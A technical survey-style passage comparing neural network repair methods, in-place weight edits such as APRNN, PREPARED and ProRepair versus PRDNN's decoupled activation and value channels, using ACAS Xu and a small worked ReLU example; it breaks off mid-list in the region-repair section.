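# Repairing neural networks: added patches and decoupled channels compared with editing the weights in place

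## What a repair must do, and why changing one weight is hard to reason about

Neural network repair changes a trained network that breaks a stated requirement so that it meets the requirement, without retraining it from scratch. Most repair methods date from 2020 or later. The field grew out of neural network verification, which provides programs that either prove that a network meets a requirement or return an input on which the network breaks it.

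*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) lists several drawbacks of using more training, the obvious method, to repair a network. Retraining a modern image classifier can take days or weeks, the original data may be private or lost, and gradient descent can change the network's behaviour on any input. If training fails to remove the fault, that doesn't prove the fault can't be removed, since other settings might have worked. Repair methods instead try to make a small change with a known effect, ideally with a proof.

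### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype of these networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The 45 networks cover different combinations of two further variables, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory.

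These are feed-forward ReLU networks, in which values pass through a series of layers from input to output without loops. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by its weights, sums them, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), to the total z. A neuron with a positive total outputs it unchanged and is called on, or active, while one with a negative total outputs zero and is called off. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons in six hidden layers, and its output layer has no ReLU.

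An input's activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on for that input. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Inside it, every ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to one affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The region is a convex polytope, a body with flat sides, and each side that lies inside the input domain is where some neuron switches.

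A network with one input shows all of this on a line. Sotoudeh and Thakur use one with three hidden neurons, the first of which is on only for negative inputs. For x from 0 to 2 it therefore contributes nothing, and the other two give

N(x) = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

Between 0 and 1, only the second neuron is on, so N(x) = −x. Between 1 and 2, the third neuron is also on and its rise cancels the second neuron's fall, so the output stays at −1. The network has two linear regions on this interval, with a boundary at x = 1, and N(0.5) = −0.5 and N(1.5) = −1.

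Larger networks have far more regions. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 possible activation patterns, though few of them occur. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results that the number of regions grows roughly as m^n for m neurons and n inputs. For 300 neurons and five inputs, that is about two trillion, ignoring constants.

### Specifications, counterexamples, points and regions

A specification is a requirement that every input in one set produce an output in another set. For a classifier, the output set might be all score vectors in which label k scores higher than every other label, which can be written as a few linear inequalities. Katz and colleagues checked a property, φ8, on one ACAS Xu network. It requires the network to report clear of conflict or continue with weak left when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left.

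A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves a specification or returns a counterexample, an input that violates it. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample. When no other step settles the search, it guesses whether a neuron is on or off, and backtracks if the guess fails. In the worst case it would try every on/off pattern. On property φ8 it made 116,697 of these guesses, called case splits, and after 40,102 seconds, about eleven hours, returned a counterexample on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. The network's developers planned to retrain it.

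A counterexample shows that the network violates the specification, but not which of the two is wrong. Katz and colleagues tested another property, φ2, on 36 networks, and it failed on 35. These networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. A repair method takes the specification as given, so it would have removed the behaviour.

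Point repair, the smaller of the two kinds of repair problem, requires correct outputs on finitely many inputs. Throughout the next three sections, the specification for the small network above is a point repair that requires N(0.5) to lie between −1 and −0.8, and N(1.5) between −0.2 and 0. Currently N(0.5) is −0.5, which is too high, and N(1.5) is −1, which is too low.

Region repair requires correct outputs on every input in a continuous set. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example for the same network, N(x) must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for all x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network violates this for every x in that interval above 0.8, so there are infinitely many counterexamples, and correcting a finite list of them would not prove that the whole interval is repaired. This is usual in practice. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*,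 point out that a faulty input almost always has infinitely many faulty neighbours in its own linear region.

Linear regions also make region repair possible. Each region is a polytope on which the network is affine, so if the permitted outputs form a convex set and the outputs at the region's corners are all permitted, the output for every input in the region is permitted too. Checking corners may not be enough for ACAS Xu's φ8, which permits either of two advisories, because the union of two convex sets need not be convex. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required one particular advisory of the two at each corner, chosen using the faulty network's scores. This requirement is stronger than φ8, so a network that meets it on a set of inputs also meets φ8 there.

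### Locality, drawdown and generalisation

A repair must correct the network's outputs on the faulty inputs and preserve the rest of its behaviour. Correcting those outputs alone is easy, since a constant function will sometimes do it.

Locality is the degree to which a repair leaves outputs unchanged on inputs it was not meant to affect. Fu and Li's strict version for ReLU networks requires the function to stay exactly the same on every linear region that does not touch the repaired one. Regions that do touch it may change, but any that met the specification before the repair must still meet it afterwards.

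Experiments usually report drawdown, the accuracy lost on inputs outside the repair set, and generalisation, the accuracy gained on inputs that share the fault but were not in the repair set. Both depend on which test sets the experimenter picks. In one experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a classifier of handwritten digits that failed on images with added fog. They measured generalisation on 10,000 foggy digits and drawdown on the same digits without the fog. For a set of misclassified photographs, they did not measure generalisation because the photographs had no feature in common.

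Drawdown, the accuracy a repair loses on ordinary inputs, means little without the success rate on the repair set. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested repairs on a nine-class version of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary images but only 18.6% of the repair set, 752 photographs from a collection that commonly fools such networks. Fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent from the trained weights on the repair set, fixed all 752 photographs but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 13.4 or 15.4 percentage points, depending on the settings. A more cautious variant, which changed a single layer and stopped early, lost no accuracy on ordinary images but left accuracy on the photographs almost unchanged, at 18.2% or 19.4%.

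Low drawdown is also weaker evidence than locality, because a repair can shift the output over the whole input space without changing any predicted label on the test set. That shift may matter later, for instance when someone repairs the next fault.

### What happens when one weight changes

Take the small network and raise the weight on the third neuron's input from 1 to 2, leaving its bias at −1. The neuron now computes max(0, 2x − 1) in place of max(0, x − 1), and the outputs become:

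| x | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |

The slope on the right has gone from 0 to 1, as one might have intended. But the neuron now switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, so the inputs from 0.5 to 1 have moved from one region to the other. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling, because the same weights in a ReLU network determine both where the regions lie and what the function does inside them.

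Because of coupling, editing one weight can change the output well beyond the inputs being repaired. One edit of size 1 altered the output for every input above 0.5, and beyond x = 1 the change equals x, so it would grow without limit on a longer interval. A small change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in the function, which is Fu and Li's main objection to methods that minimise the weight change. The edit also complicates region repair because it moves the corners of the regions, so checking the old corners is no longer enough.

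It also makes the arithmetic awkward. Write w for the third neuron's input weight and hold everything else fixed. The two outputs that the specification constrains are

N(0.5) = −0.5 + max(0, 0.5w − 1) and N(1.5) = −1.5 + max(0, 1.5w − 1).

As w grows, the output at 1.5 stays flat until w = 2/3 and then climbs by 1.5 per unit. The output at 0.5 stays flat until w = 2 and then climbs by 0.5 per unit. Each input puts a kink in a different place, so the outputs are not linear in w, and with many weights and many inputs the kinks multiply. (In this instance no value of w works. The output at 1.5 is right for w between about 1.53 and 1.67, but the output at 0.5 can never fall below −0.5, so some other weight has to change too.)

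Changing several layers at once adds another difficulty, because the unknown weight changes in one layer multiply those in the next. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) show this in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* by writing out the output of a two-layer example with an unknown change on every weight. If only one hidden layer may change, these products disappear but the ReLUs remain. If only the output layer may change, the problem becomes linear, and point repair with a bound on the largest weight change is a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints and can be solved in polynomial time.

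Repairing a hidden layer is hard, although the usual citation does not quite support this. Sotoudeh and Thakur state that repairing even a single layer is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur credit the formulation to Goldberger and colleagues, who turn one-layer repair into a verification query, and Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete. But turning repair into verification shows only that repair is no harder than verification.

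The missing half comes from work on training. Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, show that for a network with two hidden ReLU neurons and output weights fixed at 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of hidden weights exactly fits a given list of inputs and outputs. This is the same as point repair of one hidden layer when each input has a single permitted output, because the starting weights don't affect whether a solution exists. With a single neuron, the exact-fit problem is easy. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that exact fitting stays NP-hard even with two input dimensions, if the number of hidden neurons can grow and the output weights can have either sign.

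The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer. If someone fixed in advance which neurons are on at which repair points, each output would be linear in the layer's weights, the on-off conditions would be linear inequalities, and a single linear program would settle the question. The difficulty is the number of possible on-off patterns. The running example, with two active neurons and two points, has 16, which one could check by hand. The best exact algorithm that Froese and Hertrich report for training such networks takes time that grows as 2^k · n^(dk), for n points, k neurons and d input dimensions. With five inputs and fifty neurons, the exponent on n is 250. These are worst-case results, and many particular repairs are quick. But unless P = NP, they rule out a polynomial-time method that always finds an exact repair of a hidden layer or proves that none exists.

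### Three designs

Repair methods deal with the coupling in three broad ways. An in-place edit keeps the architecture and changes some of the existing weights, which requires either a hard search or limiting the edit to layers where the search is easy. A decoupled network holds two copies of the weights, an activation channel that determines which neurons are on and a value channel that computes the output. The repair changes only the value channel. A patch module leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small subnetwork to correct its output, with a guard that restricts the correction to inputs near the fault.

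The designs differ in four ways. The first is locality, meaning how far from the faulty inputs the output changes and whether anything bounds the change. The second is what a method can prove, for points or for whole regions, and up to what size of network. The third is the size of the repaired network and the computation needed to run it, since a second set of weights or an added module has to fit on the same aircraft. The fourth is re-verification, which means proving again, for the repaired network, the properties that the original satisfied or was meant to satisfy. This can take a lot of computing even for small networks. Katz and colleagues spent 394,517 seconds, about four and a half days of computing, to prove one property on 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four.

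## The case for editing the weights in place

The main appeal of editing weights in place is that the network's architecture stays the same. After such a repair, an ACAS Xu network still has seven layers and 13,350 parameters, so it needs the same memory and time per decision and runs on the same code. It is also still an ordinary ReLU network, so any verifier that could read the original can read the repaired version.

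Editing the weights in place can also correct similar inputs that were not part of the repair. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) compares in-place repairs with a lookup table that overrides a digit classifier on 100 foggy images and leaves its output on every other image unchanged. The table did not improve accuracy on other foggy digits, while the in-place repairs raised it by 19 to 32 percentage points, depending on the network.

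Every in-place method has to cope with coupling, and each does so by giving something up.

### Searching for the smallest change

Goldberger and colleagues look for weights that correct the network's errors on a list of inputs while staying as close as possible to the original weights. They measure closeness by either the largest change to any one weight (the L∞ norm) or the total size of all the changes (the L1 norm). Verifiers usually search over inputs to a network with fixed weights, but this method fixes the input and has the verifier search for changes to the weights of one layer.

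Their worked example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two scores. On the input (3, 4) the hidden neurons have totals of −5 and 2, the scores come out as −2 and 2, and the network picks label 2. Suppose label 1 is correct. With w1 to w4 as the unknown changes to the four hidden-layer weights, the hidden totals become

3w1 + 4w3 − 5 and 3w2 + 4w4 + 2.

These two sums, followed by the ReLUs and the unchanged output layer, form a small new network whose inputs are the four changes. A verifier then checks whether some input with every entry between −δ and δ makes the first score at least as high as the second. A binary search over δ finds the smallest repair, up to a chosen tolerance.

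This example is small enough to solve by hand. At δ = 2/7, the second neuron's total can fall to zero. Both hidden neurons are then off and both scores are 0, a tie that the requirement allows. For label 1 to win outright, the first neuron has to switch on, which requires δ above 5/7. The size of the minimal repair therefore depends a good deal on whether the specification allows ties. If only the output layer may change, the smallest repair changes two weights by 1 each and again produces a tie.

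The construction makes one copy of the new network for each faulty input, and all the copies share the same unknown changes. The verifier's task grows quickly, and Goldberger and colleagues changed only the output layer in their experiments.

One of these experiments tests whether a small change in the weights means a small change in behaviour. It uses a digit classifier trained with 100 watermarks, which are secret inputs to which the owner trains the network to give an unexpected label, in order to prove ownership later. The experiment computes the smallest weight change that removes each watermark. When the size of the change was measured by the L∞ norm, removing a single watermark cut accuracy from 97% to 87% on average. Under the L1 norm, accuracy fell to 94% on average, but to 56% in the worst case. Removing 25 watermarks at once under the L∞ norm cut average accuracy to below 10%.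 The method proves that the weight change is minimal, but this does little to protect the rest of the network's behaviour.

To repair a region rather than a list of points, Goldberger and colleagues correct a list of known counterexamples, verify the specification on the new network, add any new counterexample to the list, and repeat. On an ACAS Xu network, the first two rounds each changed one weight in the last layer and the third changed two, all by a few thousandths. They stopped the run after several days, before the verifier had finished checking the third version. They planned to change several layers by splitting the network into smaller networks, each with one changed layer. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) later introduced 3M-DNN, a tool that changes several layers.

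### Fixing the activation pattern in advance

APRNN, a tool by Tao and colleagues, limits the problem to one of the many possible on/off patterns. Before solving, it selects which neurons will be on at each repair point and adds that selection to the problem as constraints.

The point repair in the running example requires N(0.5) to lie between −1 and −0.8 and N(1.5) to lie between −0.2 and 0. The second neuron has input weight a, and the third neuron has input weight w and bias b. Originally a = 1, w = 1 and b = −1, and the third neuron is off at 0.5 and on at 1.5.

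The repair fails if we solve for the two weights by assuming that these on/off states will not change. This gives a = 1.6 and w = 2.133, which would make the outputs −0.8 and −0.2 if the states stayed fixed. But with these weights, the third neuron's total at 0.5 is 2.133 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.067, so the neuron switches on and N(0.5) is −0.733 instead of −0.8.

APRNN avoids this by writing the states down as conditions:

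- the third neuron is off at 0.5: 0.5w + b ≤ 0
- the third neuron is on at 1.5: 1.5w + b ≥ 0
- the output at 0.5 is right: −1 ≤ −0.5a ≤ −0.8
- the output at 1.5 is right: −0.2 ≤ −1.5a + 1.5w + b ≤ 0

Every condition is linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can find a solution or prove that these conditions have none. If b stays at −1, they have no solution, because the first condition requires w to be at most 2 and the last two require it to be at least 2.133. Letting the third neuron switch on at 0.5 doesn't help, because the two outputs would then require w − a to be at most 0.4 and at least 0.533. The other on/off patterns fail immediately. So with b fixed at −1, no choice of these two weights repairs the network.

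Allowing the bias to change makes the repair possible. With a = 1.6, w = 2.2 and b = −1.1, the third neuron's total at 0.5 is zero, so N(0.5) = −0.8, and N(1.5) = −2.4 + 3.3 − 1.1 = −0.2. Both outputs are within their limits.

This is why APRNN changes biases as well as weights. In each linear program it may alter the weights of one chosen layer and the biases of that layer and every later one. This restriction keeps the problem linear because two unknowns never multiply each other. The values entering the chosen layer are constants, since nothing before it changes. The later weights are also constants, and the new biases are only added.

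Among the solutions, APRNN picks one that keeps changes small, both in the parameters and in the outputs at the repair points. If the example may also change the second neuron's bias and the output bias, the largest single change falls from 1.2 to 0.32. One such solution has a = 0.68, w = 1.32 and b = −0.68, with 0.23 for the second neuron's bias and −0.23 for the output bias. The outputs of the two repairs are:

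| x | original | three changes, the largest 1.2 | five changes, the largest 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.18 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

Both repairs raise the output at x = 2 by more than 1, although the repair specification does not require it. The repair with the smaller parameter changes also lowers the output at 0 and at every negative input, while the repair with the larger changes leaves those outputs unchanged. The linear program does not include inputs outside the repair set, so minimising the parameter change limits the damage there only indirectly.

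### From points to regions

To repair a polytope of inputs, APRNN requires every corner to have the same on/off pattern of neurons as one reference point. In the first layer, each neuron's total is an affine function of the input, so if it is non-negative at all the corners, it is non-negative everywhere between them. The same holds for negative totals. The first layer is therefore affine on the polytope, which makes the second layer's totals affine too, and so on through the network. Once the whole network is affine on the polytope, it is enough to correct the corners.

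The region repair of the running example requires N(x) to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for all x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original third neuron is off at the corner 0.5 and on at the corner 1.5. With 1.5 as the reference point, the neuron must be on at both. Changing its bias from −1 to −0.5 achieves this. The output is then −x + x − 0.5 = −0.5 across the whole interval, so changing one number provably repairs all of its infinitely many inputs.

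Tao and colleagues show what goes wrong without the shared pattern. In their example the output should stay between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the two endpoints gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 there, but a neuron switches on at 2, where the output reaches 0.532. APRNN therefore solves two linear programs. The first has no output requirement and edits the first layer to move the switching point from 2 to 3, so that the network is affine on the interval. The second edits the output layer to bring the values into range. In this way APRNN can repair several layers, although each program changes the weights of only one. For one ACAS Xu repair it ran six of these preparatory programs, one per hidden layer, before editing the last layer.

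The same method works for any activation function with straight pieces. Hardswish, for example, is zero below −3, equals its input above 3, and is curved in between. APRNN keeps every input to the function out of the curved part.

APRNN can miss a repair that exists because it tries only one activation pattern. The user can then choose another layer or other reference points, and this freedom is also an advantage of editing in place. Tao and colleagues give an example with three points in one linear region, where the output must be at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3, and at most 0.5 at 3.5. No affine function can meet these constraints, because its value at 3 is the average of its values at 2.5 and 3.5, and so at most 0.45. A method that keeps the old regions fixed must therefore fail. With well-chosen reference points, APRNN moved a region boundary between the points and found a repair.

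The number of corners limits how far APRNN scales, because it adds constraints for each corner and a box in d dimensions has 2^d of them. An ACAS Xu input box has 32 corners, but a box in 16 dimensions has 65,536. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, report that the linear program for a 16-dimensional region had over a billion coefficients and took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory.

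### Bounds instead of corners

PREPARED, a method from 2024, replaces the corners with bounds that hold for every input in the region at once. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, start from a simple product. Suppose an input x can take any value from l to u and reaches a neuron through a weight w, which the repair may change. The largest possible value of xw is either lw or uw, depending on the sign of w. The linear program doesn't need to know the sign. It adds an unknown v and requires

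v ≥ lw and v ≥ uw.

Then v is at least xw for every x in the range, and both conditions are linear in w. The sum of one such v per input, plus the bias, is an upper bound on the neuron's total. Reversing the inequalities gives a lower bound.

PREPARED also bounds the ReLU's output. The upper bound must be at least 0 and at least the upper bound on the total. The lower bound is the lower bound on the total multiplied by a constant c, chosen in advance between 0 and 1. This is valid because max(0, z) is never smaller than cz.

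In the next layer, the incoming bounds are themselves unknowns, and multiplying them by unknown weights would make the problem non-linear again. PREPARED therefore changes only the biases in later layers. APRNN has similar limits on what it can edit in a single linear program. A user can also restrict the edit to the last few layers, which keeps the linear program small even when the network is large. The program requires the output bounds to lie inside the permitted set, so any solution satisfies the specification for every input in the region. The program's size depends on the network rather than on the number of corners. On 423 faulty networks and properties from a verification competition, PREPARED always found a repair within 45 seconds.

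The bounds are conservative, though, because they treat neurons as if they varied independently. The one-number repair of the running example holds the output at −0.5 over the whole interval. The second neuron ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and the third from 0 to 1, but they rise together and their effects on the output cancel. The interval bounds ignore this relationship and allow any output from −1.5 to 0.5, so PREPARED would reject this correct repair. It would accept a larger edit, with a = 0.4, a bias of 0.2 on the second neuron and w = 0.65. The third neuron then stays off, and the output falls steadily from −0.4 to −0.8.

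Later work by the same researchers constrains how a network's output changes as well as the output itself. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) edit parameters so that the network's gradients meet hard constraints. They tested this method, ProGrad, on the image classifier ResNet and the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

### Editing only the last layer

The simplest way to avoid the coupling is to edit only the output layer. Nawas, Tao and Thakur argue in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* that this layer has enough influence in vision transformers to make a good repair. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them in a stack of encoder layers, whose non-linear operations the linear programs above cannot handle. The encoder produces a single vector that represents the image, and the output layer, which is linear, turns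 that vector into one score per label.

Their 2024 method, PRoViT, changes only that last layer. The standard linear program has an unknown for every weight and bias in the layer, and it requires each image's correct label to score higher than every other label. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels, so each image adds about 1,000 constraints, and the program ran out of memory beyond 700 images.

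PRoViT shrinks the problem by changing only the weights and biases that feed the labels in the repair set. If the images to be repaired have ten different correct labels, only those ten scores can change. The correct label's score must exceed the other nine new scores and the highest score that the original network gave the image. The other 990 scores stay the same, so none can exceed that maximum, and the correct label has the highest score. This leaves about ten constraints per image and a hundredth of the unknowns. PRoViT repaired 2,000 images in 1,423 seconds and lost 0.12 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images.

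Nawas and colleagues also tried continuing gradient descent on the last layer alone until the network classified every repair image correctly. This generalised well, but it is not guaranteed to finish. Their combined version runs one round of gradient descent and then uses the linear program to correct the remaining errors.

PRoViT repairs only individual points, so its proof covers the listed images but not slightly altered copies of them. Nawas and colleagues also found that repairing the last layer alone worked poorly on ResNet152 and VGG19, two older types of image classifier. The case for PRoViT therefore depends on the quality of the vector that a vision transformer passes to its last layer.

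### Editing the early layers

Mixed-integer programming is another way to handle the activation pattern. It extends linear programming with unknowns that must be whole numbers, and an unknown limited to 0 or 1 can record whether a neuron is on. A solver can then search over patterns, though the search takes exponential time in the worst case. ProF uses mixed-integer programming for fairness repair, where a typical specification requires the same decision for two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex.

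ProRepair, the method of Ma and colleagues, uses gradient descent to change the weights without fixing the activation pattern. Ma and colleagues treat a network as a long feature extractor followed by a short classifier. They object to editing the classifier because this changes which features lead to which label for all inputs at once. ProRepair leaves the classifier alone and changes the extractor until the faulty input produces features that the classifier already maps to the right label. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. In one backdoor repair, APRNN reduced the network's accuracy by about 40%, compared with 1.5% for ProRepair.

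For a single faulty input the method has four steps.

1. Compute the input's features and draw a small box around them, typically extending 0.1 in each direction.
2. Use a verifier to compute a linear lower bound, valid throughout the box, on how far the correct label is ahead of each rival. If all the bounds are at least zero over the whole box, every set of features in it gives the right label. Ma and colleagues call this a proxy box.
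3. Otherwise, move the centre of the box to the point inside it where the failing bounds look best, and go back to step 2.
4. Once a proxy box is found, change the extractor's parameters by gradient descent until the input's features are close enough to its centre.

If the features' distance from the box's centre is at most the box's half-width, the features are inside the box and the output is correct. The algorithm stops once it has verified that the output is correct for every listed input. It doesn't need a fixed activation pattern, so it also works with smooth activation functions.

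Region repair follows the same loop as Goldberger and colleagues, with a check that takes less computation. ProRepair estimates the worst input in the region from the verifier's linear bounds, repairs the network on that input if it is a counterexample, and then tries to prove the specification for the whole region. If the proof fails, a step called property refinement cuts the region in half along the input dimension with the largest product of width and estimated influence on the output, and treats each half as a separate property. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds, so the next counterexample is more accurate and the next proof more likely to succeed. ProRepair returns a network only when it has proved every piece, and gives up when there are more than 10,000 pieces.

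On ACAS Xu, Ma and colleagues also called a complete verifier occasionally, because the linear bounds were too loose for some of the hard cases. ProRepair repaired all 36 networks they tried, each in under 21 seconds, while APRNN repaired 8. The property was φ2, whose violations had turned out to be acceptable behaviour, so the result is evidence of how well the method repairs networks, not of whether the repairs make aircraft safer.

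ProRepair proves that the repaired network meets the specification, but it doesn't look for a minimal change. Its gradient steps only move the faulty inputs' features towards their boxes, and no term in the objective preserves the network's behaviour on other inputs. In the main backdoor tests, which repaired 50 inputs per network, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 2 percentage points on average. The proof doesn't cover this accuracy, which was only measured on test images.

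## The case for separating activations from values

Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled network has separate activation and value channels. A repair changes weights only in the value channel, so it cannot switch neurons on or off. Their repair tool, PRDNN, looks for a repair of any single layer by solving a linear program, which either finds the smallest one or proves that none exists.

### How the two channels work

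An input enters both channels. The activation channel runs exactly like the original network. Each of its neurons has a partner in the value channel, which computes its own total from the value weights but does not apply the activation function f to it. It applies the tangent line to f at the activation neuron's total. If the activation neuron's total is z₀ and the value neuron's total is z, the value neuron outputs

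f(z₀) + f′(z₀)(z − z₀).

For ReLU, if z₀ is positive, the tangent is the line through the origin with slope 1, so the value neuron outputs its total unchanged. A neuron with an activation total of 1 and a value total of −1 therefore outputs −1, whereas an ordinary ReLU never outputs a negative number. If z₀ is negative, the tangent is the zero line, so the value neuron outputs zero whatever its total. At z₀ = 0, where ReLU has no tangent, Sotoudeh and Thakur choose the zero line.

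The same rule works for smooth functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. If the activation neuron's total is −1, the value neuron uses the line −0.762 + 0.42(z + 1). The network's output is the value channel's output.

### Three properties and their proofs

Any network can be converted into an equivalent decoupled network by copying its weights into both channels. Both channels receive the same input, so in the first layer each neuron and its partner have the same total z₀. The activation neuron outputs f(z₀). The value neuron outputs the value at z₀ of the tangent to f at z₀, which is also f(z₀). Both channels therefore pass the same numbers to the next layer, and the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the output.

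The output is linear in the weights of any one value layer. To see this, fix an input and change the weights of one value layer. The activation channel takes nothing from the value channel, so every tangent line stays as it was. The earlier value layers keep their weights, so the numbers entering the edited layer are constants, and its totals are sums of those constants multiplied by the new weights. From there to the output, the totals pass only through fixed lines and fixed weights. Each step is affine, so the output is an affine function of the edited weights. Write Δ for the list of weight changes and J for the Jacobian at the input x, the table that records how fast each output changes with each weight of the layer. Then

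N′(x) = N(x) + JΔ,

and this holds exactly, however large Δ is. As in an ordinary network, changes to two layers would multiply each other, so each linear program edits a single layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest handling several layers by repairing one after another or by solving a quadratic program, and leave both to future work.

Value edits also leave the linear regions unchanged. Within each linear region of the original network, the activation pattern is constant, so each value neuron uses the same line throughout. The value channel's output is therefore affine in the input, because it is a composition of affine steps. This proof requires a piecewise-linear activation function, such as ReLU, because the tangent to a curve like tanh changes from one input to the next.

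An ordinary network's output can also be approximated as a linear function of its weights, but the approximation is accurate only near the current weights. *WARP* (2026), a method for repairing the inner layers of language-processing transformers, approximates the gap between the correct label's score and the highest rival score in this way. It repeatedly solves a convex quadratic program (minimising a bowl-shaped function under linear constraints), with slack variables that let a step violate a repair constraint for a penalty. PRDNN needs neither the repetition nor the slack, because its linear formula is exact.

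### Point repair as a linear program

For each repair point, PRDNN computes the original output and the Jacobian, and turns each requirement on the output into a linear inequality in Δ. A solver then minimises either the total or the largest weight change. The program has one column for each weight in the layer and one row for each inequality. Point repair only requires the output to be exactly linear in the layer's weights, so it also works for tanh and sigmoid networks.

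In the running example, N(0.5) must lie between −1 and −0.8, and N(1.5) between −0.2 and 0. As before, a is the second neuron's input weight, w is the third neuron's, and b is the third neuron's bias. At 0.5 only the second neuron is on, and at 1.5 both are, so

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δa and N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δa + 1.5Δw + Δb.

The requirement at 0.5 puts Δa between 0.6 and 1. To meet the requirement at 1.5, 1.5Δw + Δb must then be at least 0.8 + 1.5Δa, which is at least 1.7. The smallest total change that reaches 1.7 leaves b alone and raises w by 1.133. The repair is therefore Δa = 0.6 and Δw = 1.133, and the outputs are −0.8 and −0.2.

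These are the same weights, 1.6 and 2.133, that failed as an in-place edit because the third neuron switched on at an input of 0.5. In the decoupled network, the third value neuron still has a total of 0.067 at that input, but it outputs zero because its counterpart in the activation channel has a total of −0.5.

The smallest repair only just meets the specification, so rounding can break it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them. If the change of 1.133 were rounded to 1.13, N′(1.5) would be −0.205 and the repair would fail. Adding a small safety margin to the inequalities avoids this.

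An earlier form of the method repaired one weight at a time instead of solving a linear program. *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced the design under the name "frozen networks". For a single value weight, each constraint allows an interval of changes. The method applies the smallest change that lies in as many intervals as possible, then moves on to the next weight. Changing five of an ACAS Xu network's roughly 13,000 weights stopped it from advising a turn towards the intruder in a strip of intruder positions behind the aircraft. In three tests, the method ended with between 97% and 99.994% of the constraints met, whereas a linear program over a whole layer meets all of them or proves that this is impossible.

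### What "no repair" means

PRDNN returns ⊥ when the linear program has no solution. Because the formula for the output is exact, this result proves that no change to that value layer, however large, meets the specification, a proof that fine-tuning cannot provide.

The proof covers one layer. On the 752 misclassified photographs, PRDNN repaired SqueezeNet in seven of the ten layers Sotoudeh and Thakur tried, proved that two had no repair, and ran out of time on the remaining one.

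A result of ⊥ from PRDNN also rules out only those in-place edits of that layer that keep the activation patterns at the repair points. If such an edit repaired every point, the same changes in the value channel would give the same outputs, so PRDNN would have found a repair. An edit that changes some of those patterns may still work. In the three-point example of Tao and colleagues, PRDNN must return ⊥ for every layer, while APRNN finds a repair by moving a region boundary.

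In the running example, no in-place choice of a and w works if b stays at −1, but the decoupled repair succeeds by changing only those two weights. APRNN's conditions on the activation pattern rule out this solution, and a decoupled network does not need those conditions.

Separating activations from values also lets PRDNN run in polynomial time, even though repairing a hidden layer in place is NP-hard. PRDNN solves an easier problem, in which the activation patterns stay fixed and the repaired function may be one that no ReLU network can compute.

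### Repairing a region through its corners

To repair a continuous set of inputs, PRDNN divides it along the boundaries of the original network's linear regions. The repaired network is affine on each piece, whatever the new value weights are, so if the set of permitted outputs is convex, correcting the outputs at a piece's corners corrects the whole piece. PRDNN then runs a point repair on these corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points.

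In the running example, N(x) must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for all x from 0.5 to 1.5. The boundary at x = 1 cuts this interval into two pieces, so 1 is a corner of both. PRDNN lists it twice, because the repaired network may approach different values from the two sides, and computes each copy with the activation pattern from inside its own piece. The four outputs are:

- at 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5Δa
- at 1, from the left: −1 − Δa
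- at 1, from the right: −1 − Δa + Δw + Δb
- at 1.5: −1 − 1.5Δa + 1.5Δw + Δb

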